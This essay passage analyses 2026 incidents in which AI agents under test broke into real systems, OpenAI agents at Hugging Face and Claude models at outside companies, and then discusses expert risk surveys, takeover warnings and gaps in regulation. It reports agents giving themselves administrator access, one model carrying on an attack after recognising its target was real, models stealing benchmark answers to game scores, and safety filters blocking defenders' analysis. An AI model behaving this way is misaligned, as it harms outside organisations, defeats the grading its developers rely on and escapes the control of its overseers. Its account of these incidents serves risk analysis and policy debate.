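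The delay mattered because OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July, some of them gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. The same day, a different model in a separate test gave itself administrator access by using material that earlier agents had left behind.

The agents caused limited harm to outsiders. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine, accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models.

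The accident could have been much worse. Many companies and public offices get their open-weight models from Hugging Face, so an agent that altered a popular one could have caused a correlated failure among users who had nothing to do with OpenAI's test.

The spread of capable models also helped to contain the damage. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but the models' safety filters blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. This is an argument for wide access, though the same lack of restrictions would also be useful to an attacker.

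### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, measures that wouldn't have worked with an open-weight model. It also tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity" and asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

In late August the company still had some of its work on pause and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. A version of Astra was on the market by December, so the delay lasted a few months at most, far shorter than NASA's pause after the Apollo 1 fire.

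It isn't clear that OpenAI followed its own policy. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models may have reached the level of risk at which the policy required a temporary pause in their development. OpenAI said it would take the matter to its safety committees under that policy after finishing its investigation. If the investigation is long, the policy may take effect too late to prevent much.

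### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model reached the internet and got into the real systems of outside organisations, three outside organisations in total. The earliest case dated from April.

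These accidents began when Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, although a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. When the models came across real companies, they mostly assumed the companies were part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. In another, it published harmful software on a public site, and the software ran on 15 real systems before the site removed it about an hour later.

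The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was not. The newest, a research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three isolated cases are not an experiment.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company has an interest in that reading, since an open connection is easier to fix than a model's judgement. The reading is fair for most of the runs, in which the models had false information. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which attacked even after it had worked out the truth.

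Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable accident rate because all six used the same partner's environments and four attacked the same organisation. The total number of runs is more informative because it shows that a frontier laboratory can give an unreleased model more than a hundred thousand opportunities to do harm, even though the model may have few users. Exposure in development is therefore not negligible, though it is much smaller than in a national rollout.

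Such accidents can also easily stay hidden. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic found the April case in July, and only because OpenAI had gone public after Hugging Face's announcement. Meta later disclosed that its models had also hacked real systems during testing. With weaker monitoring at Hugging Face, all of these accidents might have stayed unknown for much longer, and there may well be others that nobody has looked for.

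### Laws that leave out testing

The European Commission may become the first regulator to penalise a developer for such an accident. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

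The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales under the EU's AI Act. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' models were undergoing internal tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers disagree. The Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, after all the disclosed breaches at the two companies.

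The AI Kill Switch Act, an American bill that two members of Congress introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the problem. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. It would also make them report certain events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, but only if they happened outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The break-in happened during a structured test, so the developer wouldn't have had to report it.

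The exemptions made more sense when a test could harm only the people running it. A developer's test can now affect a company that doesn't know about it, and the law may treat that as research, whereas a hospital that uses an AI model on its patients has to follow medical rules.

### Whether competition was to blame

More than half a dozen people with knowledge of the matter said OpenAI had been using increasingly aggressive training methods in a race with Anthropic for the best cyber security capabilities, according to a news report excerpted by OODA Loop. Some of them said OpenAI had received warnings that this training could lead to a breakaway hack.

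OpenAI's technical report supports part of this account. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their environment when their tools didn't work, and the training process sometimes rewarded them for it. But a developer with no rivals could make the same mistake, because automated scoring checks whether a model has produced the right answer and can easily reward a model that got it by cheating.

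Evidence of pressure on schedules is clearer, though it's older and concerns checks before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said its tests had become more efficient, partly through automation, which is plausible for known dangers but less so for unknown ones.

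The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Even so, this is roughly the reasoning of the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where each team decides how careful to be based on how careful the others are.

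More time for testing would not have prevented the July accident, though. The models escaped during a test, and a longer test in the same environment would have given them more time to escape. OpenAI needed better containment and a quicker response to alerts. A deadline could explain why staff let the test continue on 27 June, but Axios reports no such link. Anthropic could also have easily avoided its mistake by checking the internet connection before the tests began.

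Competition probably contributed to OpenAI's accident, given what the insiders said, but the evidence is weaker for Anthropic's. Three rivals had similar accidents within months, which could mean that all of them were rushing. It could equally mean that their models all became capable of causing such accidents at about the same time, before anyone knew how to contain them. Every leading developer has competitors, so there is no developer without them to use as a comparison.

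This second explanation is close to Gan's step hazard. The danger would remain even if there were only one laboratory, although that laboratory could stop after the first alert without falling behind a competitor.

### What 272 experts expect

The accidents of 2026 were small, so estimates of much larger ones depend on expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) is the broadest recent survey. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. This is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior participant decide the result. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the next five years.

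They rated severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation. Two risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
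| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |

These figures assume that governments and companies carry on as they are, in which case the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. When the experts assumed pragmatic precautions instead, only five risks stayed above 10%. The five include dangerous capabilities but not competitive dynamics. The experts therefore seem to think that such precautions can reduce the risk from racing, which is a more hopeful view than Gan's account of the White House Accord.

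Neither the 16.6% estimate for competitive dynamics nor the estimate for dangerous capabilities separates the risk of a frontier race from that of broad state-driven deployment. Saeri and colleagues define competitive dynamics as rapidly "developing, deploying, and applying" AI for strategic or economic advantage, which would also cover a ministry that rushes AI into 10,000 clinics to catch up with another country. The dangerous capabilities category includes harm from deliberate misuse as well as accidents.

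The death and financial thresholds for catastrophe also differ in severity. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the value American agencies use in assessing safety rules, a million deaths equal a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold of $100 billion. Two experts could therefore both answer 15%, one with an expensive software failure in mind and the other a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that their figures describe beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The confidence intervals show how precisely they measured the experts' average opinion, which could still be wrong.

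Combining the percentages gives another reason to doubt that they are literal. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be 85%. Some of the experts may believe that, but it seems more likely that the risks overlap, as the study says, and that people who consider many dangers one at a time give each too much weight.

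The ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers, because a general tendency to exaggerate would raise the estimates for all the risks. The experts also judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible. Hugging Face's experience fits this view, since it was harmed by a test it had no part in.

### Warnings of an AI takeover

Some specialists expect much worse. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. A takeover would count as an accident if no person intended it, and it might be irreversible.

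Christiano starts from how developers train their models. Training rewards a model for high scores, not for actually helping people, and he worries that models are learning to game the grading. The July break-in illustrates the first part of this argument. OpenAI's models stole the answers to ExploitGym to get a high score, and OpenAI found that its training may have encouraged such behaviour.

The argument also requires a step from cheating to taking control. A model that games every test might come to treat human oversight as another obstacle to a high score. But the agent at Hugging Face pursued a narrow goal and simulated its destructive commands instead of running them, and a medium-sized company stopped it. A more capable model might be harder to stop. The case shows that Christiano's mechanism is real, but not whether it would extend to taking control.

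The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose worked example supplied Gan's 75%, also thinks the dangerous period is close. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is evidence about timing, but much weaker evidence about whether a fast takeoff would end in catastrophe, and the 75% is only an assumption.

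### The case for slower effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what models can do. They accept that AI will be transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

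One of their reasons is a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended tasks. A model can practise mathematics millions of times and find out each time whether it was right, but nobody can grade a million attempts at running a health ministry. An AI might therefore become superhuman at proofs and software while remaining unreliable at much of the work that a takeover would require. Hacking, however, is checkable, because a model either gets into a system or doesn't.

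If organisations decide how quickly they adopt AI, accidents will mostly happen in ordinary work and be spread over years, which would leave time to learn from them. A government that orders fast adoption would reduce that time, so on this view a diffusion strategy deserves more concern than it gets from people who worry mainly about AI takeover.

The break-in at Hugging Face is an awkward case for the argument because the harm reached the company without any organisation having to change. Nobody outside OpenAI, including Hugging Face, had adopted OpenAI's prototype. But the outcome supports another of the paper's claims, that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. After OpenAI's internal safeguards failed, the last line of defence was Hugging Face's own good monitoring, staff who responded quickly and a model it could run itself.

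### Why the disagreement matters

Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. Set beside the other estimates, it gives a sense of how far apart informed people are:

| Source | Event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
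| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from competitive dynamics | Five years | 16.6% |
| AI Futures Project, as used by Gan | Catastrophic failure or loss of control | An 18-month takeoff | 75% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | "High" |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different events. Extinction is far less likely than a loss of $100 billion, and Gan's figure applies only if labs race to superhuman AI. Experts also disagree about whether training produces models that people can control, and about how much a very capable model could do before anyone stopped it.

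New incidents will not settle this disagreement quickly. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and another at 75%, and both think a break-in like July's is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. After the break-in, they should raise their estimates to about 6% and 86%, which are still far apart.

The disagreement can determine which strategy a government should choose. Suppose that a rushed rollout would cause 20,000 extra deaths over five years, and that joining a frontier race would raise the chance of an accident that kills a million people. The race does more expected harm if it raises that chance by more than two percentage points. Someone who trusts the higher estimates would easily believe in an increase of that size, while someone who thinks organisations will slow everything down might put it well below one point.

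The arithmetic is much more lopsided for extinction. With eight billion people alive, an added risk of one in 400,000 amounts to 20,000 expected deaths. Even the tournament's forecasters, who were the least alarmed, gave a total risk thousands of times larger than that. Taken at face value, such calculations would give a government reason to worry about the race on almost any estimate, though a government may reasonably hesitate to let a guess about a tiny probability outweigh deaths it can count.

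Both calculations depend on how much one country's decision to race would add to the danger, given that others are already racing, and none of these experts estimated that.
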